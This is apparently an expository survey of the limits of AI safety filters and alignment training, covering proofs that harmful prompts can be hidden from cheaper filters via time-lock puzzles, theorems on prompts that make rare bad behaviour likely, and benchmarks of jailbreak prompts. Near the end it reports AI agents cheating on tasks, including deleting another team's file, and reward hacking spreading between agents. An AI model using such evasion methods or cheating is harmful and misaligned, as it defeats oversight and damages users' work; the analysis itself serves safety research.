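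The paper's main theorem is about rulebooks in which every verdict comes with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. When an action is banned, one such rulebook can list every unsafe program, because the evidence is the step at which the program performs the action. No such rulebook can list every safe program without also listing some unsafe ones.

For some requirements, neither the compliant programs nor the violating ones have a complete rulebook. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is that a program must publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives. Outputs that agree so far may differ later, and an output missing from one run may only be late.

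A filter can reject some safe programs and still be sound. The simplest such filter rejects any program whose code contains the forbidden action, even in a part that never runs. Pérez-Acle tested this rule on every possible machine with three to five internal states. It never admitted an unsafe machine, but it admitted only 71.9% of the safe three-state machines and 47.3% of the safe five-state ones. eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, uses a more sophisticated filter, a verifier that admits only programs it can prove safe.

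Better rules admit more safe programs, but a sound rulebook always leaves some out. For any such rulebook, a programmer can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rulebook contained that certificate, the program would be unsafe and the rulebook unsound. Since the rulebook is sound, there is no certificate and the program searches forever. The program is therefore safe, but the rulebook omits it. It is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates.

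If programs may run for at most T steps, a filter can always be right by running each one in isolation for T steps and observing what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no filter that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. The proof uses a program that runs the filter on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the filter predicted, which it has time to do if the filter finishes well before the limit.

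Among 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and a trial run of 128 steps caught all of the unsafe ones. A filter may therefore do very well against programs that are unsafe by accident, but an adversary may write programs specifically to defeat it.

Often a monitor can let the program run and block the forbidden action when the program attempts it, so the filter doesn't need to predict anything. This works for any ban on an action that the monitor can recognize and intercept. A later section discusses how to build such a boundary between an agent and its tools.

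### Hiding harm from a cheaper filter

The main obstacle to filtering a chatbot's text is the computation a filter needs, not Rice's theorem. With a length limit, there are finitely many prompts and responses, so a correct filter exists in principle for any fixed definition of harm. But companies usually want a filter to use much less computation than the model it guards, and Ball and colleagues prove that this can make the filter's task impossible.

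In this setting, a filter reads each prompt and decides whether to pass it to a language model that answers some prompts harmfully. The filter's builders may try prompts on the model beforehand but have no access to its internal workings. The filter must also let through nearly all prompts from some source of harmless ones, since otherwise a filter that blocked everything would succeed.

The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a problem that is quick to create but takes a set amount of time to solve. Rivest and colleagues proposed one in 1996. The creator multiplies two large primes p and q to get n, picks a number r, and asks for

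r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder when n divides r raised to the power 2^t. The only known way to compute this without p and q is to square r, take the remainder, and repeat t times. More computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Someone who knows p and q can first reduce the exponent 2^t to its remainder modulo (p − 1)(q − 1), which makes the rest quick.

As a small example, let n = 7 · 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The slow method, squaring ten times modulo 77, gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The creator instead reduces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 modulo 6 · 10 = 60, which leaves 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16 directly. In a real puzzle, n has hundreds of digits and t may be in the millions.

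Ball and colleagues encrypt a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. They prepare the puzzle so that both it and the encrypted request look like random bits to anyone without time to solve the puzzle. They then use these bits, instead of truly random ones, to choose the words of a harmless-looking prompt. The model in the proof recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that doesn't run long enough to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

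The full theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a way to generate harmful prompts for it such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. "Significantly faster" usually means that the model takes t steps and the filter takes at most t^ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.9 and the model took a trillion steps, no filter limited to about 63 billion steps could tell the prompts apart. The theorem leaves open whether a filter that is twice as fast as the model must fail.

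The theorem is also only an existence result. The model in the proof has a special mode for finding and solving hidden puzzles, and Ball and colleagues call its behaviour stylized. They do not show that any existing model has such a mode. They rule out a low-compute filter that is guaranteed to work for every possible model, including models that the filter's builders can't inspect. They conclude that government auditors should have access to a model's internals. That seems a fair inference, though an auditor with access would still need a way to find such a mode.

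An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), includes results for models that cooperate with malicious users. If the model and the user share a secret key, even a filter that runs longer than the model fails, as long as it can't run long enough to break the encryption.

The theorem assumes that harmless prompts are varied, so a filter can avoid its conclusion by accepting only a few fixed prompts. If the filter accepts only eight, the choice among them carries only three bits, too few to hide a puzzle. Such a filter rejects almost every harmless prompt, much as a sound program checker rejects some safe programs.

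Ball and colleagues prove that filters that reword prompts also fail, but their proof covers only rewording mild enough to preserve a watermark, which is a hidden statistical mark in the text. They note that no known watermark survives every kind of edit.

### When the harm is in the output

A filter that reads the model's response has more information to use, but Ball and colleagues prove that it can still fail, even if it can run for longer than the model. For every model M, there is another model M′ that has a similar running time and whose outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from those of M. The outputs of M′ are harmful under some measure of harm. The proof again assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

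The construction includes its own measure of harm, which extracts a puzzle hidden in the output, solves it, and classifies the output as harmful or not based on the solution. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this measure, which represents the world in which the output eventually takes effect.

The theorem applies only when no quick program can recognize harmful outputs, because such a program would itself be the filter the theorem rules out. It therefore doesn't apply to a response that openly explains how to build a bomb. Ball and colleagues have in mind cases like a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering the company away from clients with certain characteristics.

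In the proof, solving the puzzle takes exponentially longer than running the model, so nobody could unlock the harmful message in practice. If the puzzle were easier, a person could unlock the message, but so could a filter with the same time and method. The practical danger arises when users will use more computation on an output than the company will use to check it. Ball and colleagues construct a measure of harm that can only be judged by executing the output in the world. They conclude that the same is true of harm in general, but they don't show this.

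Both theorems assume that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone who could factor n quickly could use the creator's shortcut to break the puzzle of Rivest and colleagues. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*, a 2026 article in The Rupture Brief, the joint statement names no affected algorithm, so it doesn't settle whether factoring has become easier.

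Even if it has, the theorems could still hold. Ball and colleagues cite newer time-lock puzzles based on a version of a problem called learning with errors, which researchers believe is hard even for quantum computers. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, several of which rely on closely related problems. So nothing published by early December 2026 refutes the assumption, though nobody has proved it either.

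### What existing filters catch

Ball and colleagues also tested two widely available filters, Meta's Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma, on 1,097 prompts designed to get around safety measures. They used three language models fine-tuned to answer harmful questions, and applied each filter first to the prompt and then to the response.

| Filter | Prompts blocked | Responses blocked, among prompts that passed | Passed both checks |
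|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 66% | 33–41% | 20–23% |
| ShieldGemma | 21% | 10–17% | 66–71% |

The ranges cover the three models, and the last column is calculated from the other two. These failures are not examples of the theorem about prompts. Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), more than two of the models it guarded, which have 3 billion and 7 billion. Being much smaller than the model therefore does not explain why the filter was weaker at recognizing harm.

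Block rates also mean little without the rate of false alarms, since a filter that blocks everything catches 100% of harmful outputs. Most filters score each output and block those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless text. Anthropic's biology filter for Claude Fable 5 began at the strict end of this trade-off. Ray shows that, for any given rate of missed violations, the information available to a filter sets a minimum rate of false alarms, which only better information can lower.

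Ray also describes how to set the threshold so that the chance of missing a violation has a guaranteed limit. Suppose a developer collects 99 violations and sets the threshold at their lowest score. If the next violation comes from the same source, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below all 99 and the filter misses it is at most 1 in 100. With only 99 examples, the filter would have to block everything to guarantee a limit of 1 in 1,000.

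This is an average-case guarantee over the random choice of examples and of the next violation. It fails if an adversary rewrites violations to score lower. It can also fail without an adversary, because an agent may respond to a block by trying something else, so error rates from runs without the filter may not hold once it is in place.

### Must a filter leave some harm behind?

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that a filter with a limited query budget cannot reduce the rate of harmful outputs to zero. They assume that training has left harmful outputs in the model's support, and that the filter may query the model at most q times per prompt. Their proposition is that for each q, the rate has a positive lower bound that holds for every such filter.

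As stated, the proposition is false. A filter that answers every prompt with the same refusal makes no queries and produces no harm, and the paper's definition allows it. One of the supporting theorems does exclude this filter, but only because it compares filters with an ideal one that removes the harmful outputs and keeps all others in their original proportions. A filter that always refuses is far from that ideal because it removes the useful outputs too.

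The proposition becomes true if the filter must return one of the outputs it has drawn from the model. If each draw is harmful with probability h, all q draws are harmful with probability h^q, in which case even a perfect judge has nothing safe to return. This minimum probability of returning a harmful output is above zero for every q, but it shrinks quickly as q grows. With h = 0.42 and 16 draws, it is below one in a million.

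Dutt and colleagues measured far higher rates. Their simplest filter draws q responses, scores the risk of each from keywords, and returns the one with the lowest score.

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion parameters) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

If every prompt were equally risky, h^q would be tiny, so something else must keep these rates up. Some prompts may draw a harmful response almost every time, or the keyword score may fail to pick out the safe responses. The labels may also keep the rates up. Dutt and colleagues counted a response as harmful, without having people judge it, if it contained signs such as step-by-step instructions or terms from computer hacking, unless it also contained a strong refusal. A sound lesson on protecting a website could easily meet that description.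 If every useful answer to a prompt meets it, choosing among those answers can't bring the measured rate to zero, even if none of them is harmful.

Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and that the measured floors are not definitive lower bounds. The figures don't clearly show a floor for the larger model, because its rate fell by another quarter between 16 and 64 queries, the largest budget they tried.

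## Does training remove unsafe outputs or only make them rarer?

In their argument about filters, Dutt and colleagues assumed that training leaves harmful outputs in a model's support. This is true of ordinary language models because, as explained earlier, softmax never gives a token zero probability. Training changes the scores that go into the softmax, but a token's probability would reach zero only if its score reached minus infinity, which can't happen in a finite number of finite steps.

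A probability above zero can still be extremely small. If every score lies between −20 and 20 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a token's probability can be as low as 4·10⁻²³. A response of 100 such tokens has a probability of about 10⁻²²³⁷ and will in practice never occur by chance. The softmax argument shows that training alone can't exclude an output, but not how rare training can make it or whether an adversary can make it common again.

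### What a penalty does to probabilities

Developers often train a language model with rewards while penalizing it for moving too far from the model they started with, called the reference model. For a prompt x, training looks for the distribution of responses π that maximizes

J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the responses y. The second measures how far π has moved from the reference model π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The number β sets the weight on this divergence.

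The best possible distribution is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this with calculus, but Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that algebra is enough. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into J gives

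J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π\*.

An exponential is never zero, so π\* gives some probability to every response that the reference model could produce. Suppose harmful responses to a prompt start with a total probability of 10⁻³, their reward is 10 lower than that of all other responses, and β is 1. Training to the optimum multiplies their odds by e⁻¹⁰ (about 1/22,000), which reduces their total probability to about 4.5·10⁻⁸, or one response in 22 million.

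The best distribution gives harmful responses a small positive probability, although one that never produced them would also have a finite KL penalty. Let p be the probability of a harmful response. Per unit of probability, raising p slightly lowers the expected reward by 10 and the penalty by about log(10⁻³/p). Near p = 0, the reduction in penalty is larger than any fixed loss of reward, and it stays above 10 until p reaches 4.5·10⁻⁸.

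By contrast, an output that has zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability after training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty would otherwise be infinite. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result for tasks where each response either succeeds or fails. If the reference model succeeds on a prompt with probability 0 or 1, the optimum is to leave the model unchanged on that prompt. If success means avoiding harm, the optimal model is perfectly safe on a prompt only if the reference model already was.

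A smaller β lowers the probability of harmful responses further, to about 4·10⁻⁴⁷ in the example at β = 0.1. With no KL penalty, the optimum would give zero probability to everything except the responses with the highest reward. A softmax model could approach that optimum but never reach it.

Repeated training can make unsafe outputs rarer still. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) describes a method whose penalty measures distance from the recent version of the model that generated the training responses, so reductions can compound over several rounds. Five rounds that each reached the optimum would multiply the odds in the example by e⁻⁵⁰.

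### Why the real reduction may be smaller

The formula describes a perfect optimizer with a correct reward. Suppose the grader misses 1% of the harmful probability in the example and rewards those responses like any others. The missed responses then keep a total probability of about 10⁻⁵, more than 200 times that of all the harmful responses the grader caught, and increasing the penalty would not make them rarer.

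The range of the reward also limits how much training can reduce the odds of a harmful response. The GPT-5 reward that Yuan and colleagues describe lies between 0 and 1, so the rewards of two responses can differ by at most 1. With β = 1 in the objective above, this reward could reduce the odds by at most a factor of e, about 2.7. Reducing them by a factor of e¹⁰ would need a β of 0.1.

Training also samples fewer harmful responses as they become rarer. If a harmful response has a probability of 4.5·10⁻⁸, a million draws have only about a 4% chance of including it. Any further reduction must then come mostly from what the model learns from other responses.

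The result also depends on the prompt. If the reference model gives a harmful response to a prompt 99.9% of the time, the same penalty still leaves about a 4.3% chance of a harmful response. This figure holds only if training reaches the optimum for that prompt, which may never have appeared in training.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured how reward training changes what a model can produce, using correct answers instead of harmful ones. It compared models before and after training on problems whose answers a program can check. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, a small model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both versions solved all of them. Training had made correct answers much more common, but the original model could already produce them given enough attempts.

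Training also made some correct answers harder to find. One trained model failed on 175 questions that the original had solved at least once in a thousand or more attempts, and solved 48 that the original had not. The trained model may still be able to produce the lost answers, because a test with 1,024 attempts has about a 90% chance of missing an answer whose probability is 1 in 10,000.

Because no probability reaches zero, later training can reverse the reduction. In the formula, a penalty of 10 multiplies the odds by e⁻¹⁰, and a reward of 10 in a second round of training multiplies them by e¹⁰, which restores the original model exactly. Anyone who can download a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can attempt this reversal.

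### Where zeros come from

A program that chooses the next token can give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. The simplest method always takes the most probable token. *Nucleus sampling* keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen level, such as 95%, and drops the rest. A hard mask, like the format rule described earlier, sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero whatever their scores. Numerical rounding can also create zeros, but nobody chooses which outputs it removes.

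Nucleus sampling doesn't guarantee safety, because which tokens it gives zero probability depends on the context. Suppose the threshold is 95% and, after one prompt, the first word of a refusal has a probability of 97% and the first word of a harmful answer has 1%. The sampler drops the harmful word. If another prompt reverses the two probabilities, the sampler drops the refusal and the output is certain to begin with the harmful word. A mask can block forbidden tokens in every context, but only if a program can identify them from the text so far.

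### How context can make rare behaviour common

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied whether a prompt can bring back behaviour that training has made rare. They describe the model's distribution over whole texts as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component of the model's output distribution, and P₊ is a well-behaved one. Sampling from the model is like picking one of them before the first sentence, P₋ with probability α, and drawing the entire text from it. After training, α may be tiny.

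The text so far is evidence about which writer is at work. By Bayes' rule, after a text s the odds of the bad writer are

α/(1 − α) · P₋(s)/P₊(s)

If s is much more typical of P₋ than of P₊, it raises the odds that the model's next sentence comes from P₋. The prompt changes which part of the mixture dominates without changing the network's weights.

The theorem needs two conditions. First, P₋'s sentences must score at most some negative number γ on average after every possible prompt, on a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Second, the components must be *β-distinguishable*, meaning that however many sentences P₋ has already generated, its next one provides on average more than β nats of evidence that the text came from P₋. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e. This β is unrelated to the β in the KL penalty.

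Under these conditions, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero. A sufficient length, in sentences, is

(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

If α = 10⁻⁶ and each sentence adds one nat of evidence for the bad writer, the two writers reach even odds after about 14 sentences, since log(10⁶) is about 13.8. After 20 sentences, the odds are almost 500 to 1 in favour of the bad writer. If training made α a thousand times smaller, reaching even odds would take only about seven more sentences.

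Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to several common defences. If the developer puts instructions for good behaviour before the user's text, the sufficient length grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊, so the user needs more text. If a perfect judge picks the best of n responses, the sufficient length grows by log(n)/β. When β is one nat per sentence, choosing among 1,000 responses adds about seven sentences.

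Limiting the length of prompts may therefore help. With α = 10⁻⁶, ten sentences that each provide one nat of evidence would raise the bad writer's probability to only about 2%. But a limit below the length given by the theorem does not guarantee safety. That length is sufficient to produce the unsafe output, but shorter prompts may also work, because some sentences may provide far more evidence than the average.

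Wolf and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 13B chat. They used a model fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋, because nobody knows how to extract the true components. From their measurements, they estimated even odds of bad behaviour after about three sentences, close to the length at which the model's behaviour actually changed. Across their experiments, log(1/α) ranged from 18 to 30 (α from about 10⁻⁸ down to 10⁻¹³), and β ranged from 5 to 20.

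They also found that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the same kind of model before safety training. They conjecture that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell from good behaviour. The two effects could cancel out. If training lowered α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹³ and made β five times larger, the number of sentences needed for even odds would fall slightly.

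### Does the mixture assumption do all the work?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah proposed a counterexample to an early version of the theorem. In it, a model outputs "A" with probability 0.8 whatever the prompt. The rest of the time, it outputs "C" if there is no prompt and "B" if there is one. Only "C" is bad, so adding a prompt can't make bad behaviour more likely.

The counterexample fails because the theorem requires P₋ to behave badly after every prompt, and Shah's bad component outputs the harmless "B" after any prompt. Shah had read the condition as requiring bad behaviour after at least one prompt, and withdrew the counterexample when another commenter pointed out the mistake. Shah still found the theorem uninformative, because if bad behaviour is always possible and a prompt can always supply more evidence for it, it is unsurprising that enough evidence makes it likely.

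In the same discussion, Johannes Treutlein argued that the result depends mostly on the mixture assumption. He gave the example of a model that ignores its prompt, so that each sentence it writes is bad with probability α and good otherwise, whatever came before. Bad sentences are always possible and easy to distinguish from good ones, but no prompt can make the next one more likely to be bad.

This model can't be split in the way the theorem requires. If a component that wrote only bad sentences had a fixed weight w, the whole model would write n bad sentences in a row with probability at least w. The actual probability is αⁿ, which falls below any positive w as n grows. So the component's weight must be zero, even though each sentence has probability α of being bad.

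Wolf and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that any model's distribution can be written as a mixture, for example with one component for each source of training text. But this doesn't establish that one component stays bad after every prompt and keeps providing evidence at a steady rate. Suppose the first sentence provides one nat of evidence and each later sentence provides half as much as the one before. The total never exceeds two nats, so even an endless prompt multiplies the odds by at most 7.4.

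Treutlein also mentions models that can switch characters mid-text. If a model switches from a bad character to a good one after 99% of the bad character's sentences, and almost never switches back, then no prompt can raise the chance of a bad next sentence much above 1%. This would be a guarantee in the mixed form, covering every prompt, but someone would have to prove that a real network behaves this way.

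An adversary therefore can't always make a behaviour likely just because its probability is above zero. Wolf and colleagues write in their abstract that prompts can trigger any behaviour that has a finite probability, but only "within the limits of this framework". The Llama experiments are evidence that real models sometimes act like mixtures, but they covered only a few behaviours in one family of models and can't show that every rare behaviour has a persistent component behind it.

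### Networks that can produce every output

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) treats a network as a function from input vectors (lists of numbers) to output vectors, without assigning probabilities to them, and examines whether the function is *surjective*, meaning that every output has at least one input that produces it. If it is, training cannot remove any output from the set the network can produce.

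Their main theorem concerns a structure found in most modern language models:

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

LN is *layer normalization*, which rescales a vector so that its length stays below a fixed limit. The function f, the part that training shapes, can be any continuous function. The final "+ x", called a residual connection, adds the input back.

For example, suppose x is a single number instead of a vector, f(LN(x)) always lies between −3 and 3, and the target output is 5. The sum x + f(LN(x)) is at most 5 at x = 2 and at least 5 at x = 8. Because the sum is continuous, it must equal exactly 5 for some x from 2 to 8.

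For vectors, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. This says that if a continuous function maps a solid ball into itself, it leaves at least one point where it was. The steps are:

- Because LN(x) is bounded and f is continuous, the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds some number M.
- For a target output y, define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). Its length is never more than ‖y‖ + M, where ‖y‖ is the length of y.
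- F therefore maps the ball of radius ‖y‖ + M into itself, so by Brouwer's theorem some point x\* satisfies x\* = y − f(LN(x\*)).
- Moving one term across gives f(LN(x\*)) + x\* = y, so the input x\* produces the target.

The proof does not depend on how f was trained. If each layer of a network can produce every output, the layers in sequence can too, so the result applies to whole GPT-style networks. The result covers the vectors the network computes before converting them into token probabilities.

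The softmax argument establishes only that every token has some probability after every input. Jiang and Haghtalab show that for many tokens, some input vector brings the probability as close to 1 as desired. This holds when the token's vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other token's vector. Even a program that always picks the most probable token can be made to produce such a token.

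Jiang and Haghtalab tested the idea on GPT-2, an early language model, with 45 target sentences. Twenty came from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, long after GPT-2 was trained, and the other 25 were strings of random words. A search found input vectors that made GPT-2 output each one. They conclude that when someone can choose the inputs freely, a model's ability to output a sentence is weak evidence that the sentence was in its training data.

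### Why the theorem doesn't cover ordinary prompts

A chatbot's user types tokens and can't choose arbitrary vectors. Each token in the vocabulary has one fixed vector, so prompts of limited length allow only finitely many inputs in a continuous space. The vector x\* in the proof will almost never be one of them. Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems do not directly apply to attacks through prompts.

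They also prove that generation over two steps is never surjective, even if the user can choose the vectors. Because of the same residual connection, and because f(LN(x)) is bounded, the network can move a vector by at most some distance C. In their model of generation, the network's first output vector b₁ becomes its next input, so the second output b₂ must lie within C of b₁, and no input can produce a pair of outputs further apart than that.

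Other parts of a network can have gaps too. Jiang and Haghtalab call a design "almost always surjective" if it can produce every output for all settings of its weights except a set with zero volume. Softmax attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens, doesn't meet this definition on its own. Neither does a plain two-layer network with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, 2·ReLU(x) + 1 is never below 1, and small changes to the 2 and the 1 don't remove the gap. Both become surjective with layer normalization and a residual connection around them.

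A network that can't produce some outputs may still produce all the harmful ones. To exclude a particular output, a designer has to build that restriction into the network, for instance by ending a steering network with a function that never exceeds the permitted angle.

The theorem also shows that an input exists, but not that anyone can find it. Finding it may take too much computation in the worst case, though Jiang and Haghtalab warn against relying on this, because attackers need to succeed only sometimes. An attacker may also have to know the output in advance, and someone who already has a dangerous recipe learns nothing new by making a chatbot repeat it.

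Needing to know the output in advance is less of an obstacle for someone attacking a robot, who may know exactly which movement would cause a collision. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that, for one common design of robot controller and almost any sequence of actions, some sequence of inputs produces those actions. They suggest that the input could be a video played to the robot. But the proof allows input values of any size, while a camera produces values in a fixed range, so a real video could cause a given movement only if the camera can deliver inputs that produce it.

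### Removing the knowledge instead

Penalties make a model less likely to use what it has learned. Some developers instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, or to erase it afterwards. Neither approach makes the probability of an unsafe output exactly zero, because the model's final softmax gives every token a positive probability, but both can change what an adversary has to do to get such an output.

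Suppose a dangerous procedure depends on 20 facts. A model that knows them all but usually refuses may give the whole procedure after one prompt that gets past the refusal. A model that has never seen the facts, and must guess each one from four equally plausible options, has about a 10⁻¹² chance of getting all 20 right. A prompt that only encourages this second model to answer won't improve its chances, because it has no stored facts to retrieve.

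O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this approach by filtering text about dangerous areas of biology out of the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what remained. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of related text, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

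*Unlearning* is an attempt to erase knowledge from a trained model, usually through more training. A model that no longer answers questions about a subject may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped using it, and its answers don't always show which. Retraining the model on related text is a better test, because suppressed knowledge tends to return quickly. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, models trained on filtered data withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining. This suggests that those safeguards had left much of the knowledge in place.

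Filtering works less well when the dangerous ability is close to a useful one. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, but the model's score on a hacking test fell only from 90.5% to 81%. This is probably because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix, and a developer who wants a good programming model can't filter out that skill.

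## How much safety does a small failure probability buy?

Training can make harmful outputs rare without excluding them. How much safety this provides depends on how many outputs the system produces. If each output is harmful with probability p, independently of the rest, then n outputs are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful output is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

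If the probability p that an output is harmful is one in a million, the chance of at least one harmful output is about 0.1% over a thousand outputs and 63% over a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that language models in public use process billions of queries a day. Keeping that chance to 1% over a billion outputs would require p to be about 10⁻¹¹.

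### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

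OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models, at 0.8% of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. If runs are independent, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 runs is about 55% (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0% of runs, the chance of at least one cheat passes 50% after nine runs.

These rates are uncertain. According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Over ten runs, the chance of at least one cheat could be anywhere from 11% to 56%.

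A measured rate also includes only the cheating that the tester notices. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the agents' records may miss some cases. The rates are lower bounds only if the monitor misses more cases than it flags by mistake.

### When failures are not independent

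If each run has a 0.8% chance of failing and the runs aren't assumed to be independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 runs can be anywhere from 0.8% to 80%. It is at least the risk of a single run and at most the sum of the risks of all 100.

At the low end, either all 100 runs fail or none does. For example, an update might have a 0.8% chance of introducing a fault that makes the agent cheat every time. A team that can restore one deleted file a week may not be able to restore 100 in an afternoon.

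An average can also hide one risky kind of task. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%. A company that used it only for tasks like that one would have an 89% chance of seeing it cheat at least once in ten runs.

When agents work together, one failure can cause others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Neighbours might simply have had something else in common, but other experiments varied what the agents had seen. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Catching the cheat gave limited protection, since 34% of agents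 cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. A failure rate measured on agents working alone may therefore be far too low for a team.

### From one step to many

Guarantees about a single step also weaken with repetition. Suppose that from every state in some safe set, a controller keeps the next state in the set with probability at least 1 − ε. The system then stays in the set for K steps with probability at least

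(1 − ε)ᴷ

This bound doesn't require independent failures, because the one-step guarantee holds from every state in the set, however the system got there.

A car that receives ten commands a second receives 36,000 an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability that the car stays in the set for an hour is 96.5%. For a thousand hours, it is about 2·10⁻¹⁶, which is practically zero. The car may do much better in practice, since ε bounds the failure probability even in the most dangerous state in the set, which the car may rarely reach.

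A system can have a good chance of staying safe forever if its risk per step falls quickly enough. If the risk is 1% at the first step and halves at every step after that, the total risk never exceeds 2%. The delivery drone described earlier runs a 10% risk on its way back from the bay and none once it stays at the shore.

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* that a refuge like the shore is necessary in a broad class of systems. The proof assumes that the safe region is closed and bounded, and that the next state depends continuously on the current state and the disturbance. It also assumes that the disturbances are independent draws from one distribution, which gives some probability to every part of a known, bounded range. Under these assumptions, if at least one starting state has a chance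 above zero of staying safe forever, the safe region contains an invariant set that no disturbance in the range can push the system out of.

To see why, suppose there is no such set. Then from every state, some finite sequence of disturbances drives the system out of the safe region. Because the region is closed and bounded, we can choose one number of steps N and one probability η > 0 so that, from any state in the region, the system leaves within N steps with probability at least η. The probability that it stays in the region for mN steps is therefore at most (1 − η)ᵐ, which shrinks to zero as m grows.

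The practical method in the paper therefore starts by computing an invariant set. It then uses sampled disturbances to bound the chance that the system reaches this set without first leaving the safe region.

### Average, chance and almost-sure constraints

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Safe reinforcement learning also assigns costs to dangerous events and limits them in one of three ways. Let C be the total cost of an episode, such as one drive:

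- Expected-cost constraint: the average of C is at most d.
- Chance constraint: the probability of a violation is at most δ.
- Almost-sure constraint: the probability of a violation is zero.

Suppose a crash has a cost of 100, everything else has a cost of 0, and the cost limit d is 1. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that crashes in 1% of episodes has an average cost of 1, so it meets the expected-cost constraint. It also meets a chance constraint with δ = 1%, but it violates both the almost-sure constraint and a chance constraint with δ = 0.1%.

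If a scrape costs 1, a policy that scrapes the car once in every episode and never crashes has the same average cost as the one that crashes, so the expected-cost constraint treats them alike. The constraint does limit crashes to 1% of episodes, since a higher rate would push the average above 1. To limit crashes to one in a million episodes, the designer could lower d to 10⁻⁴, but then the car could scrape in at most one episode in 10,000.

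A chance constraint limits how often violations happen but not how serious they are. An almost-sure constraint rules out violations under an assumed distribution of disturbances, but guarantees nothing if other disturbances occur.

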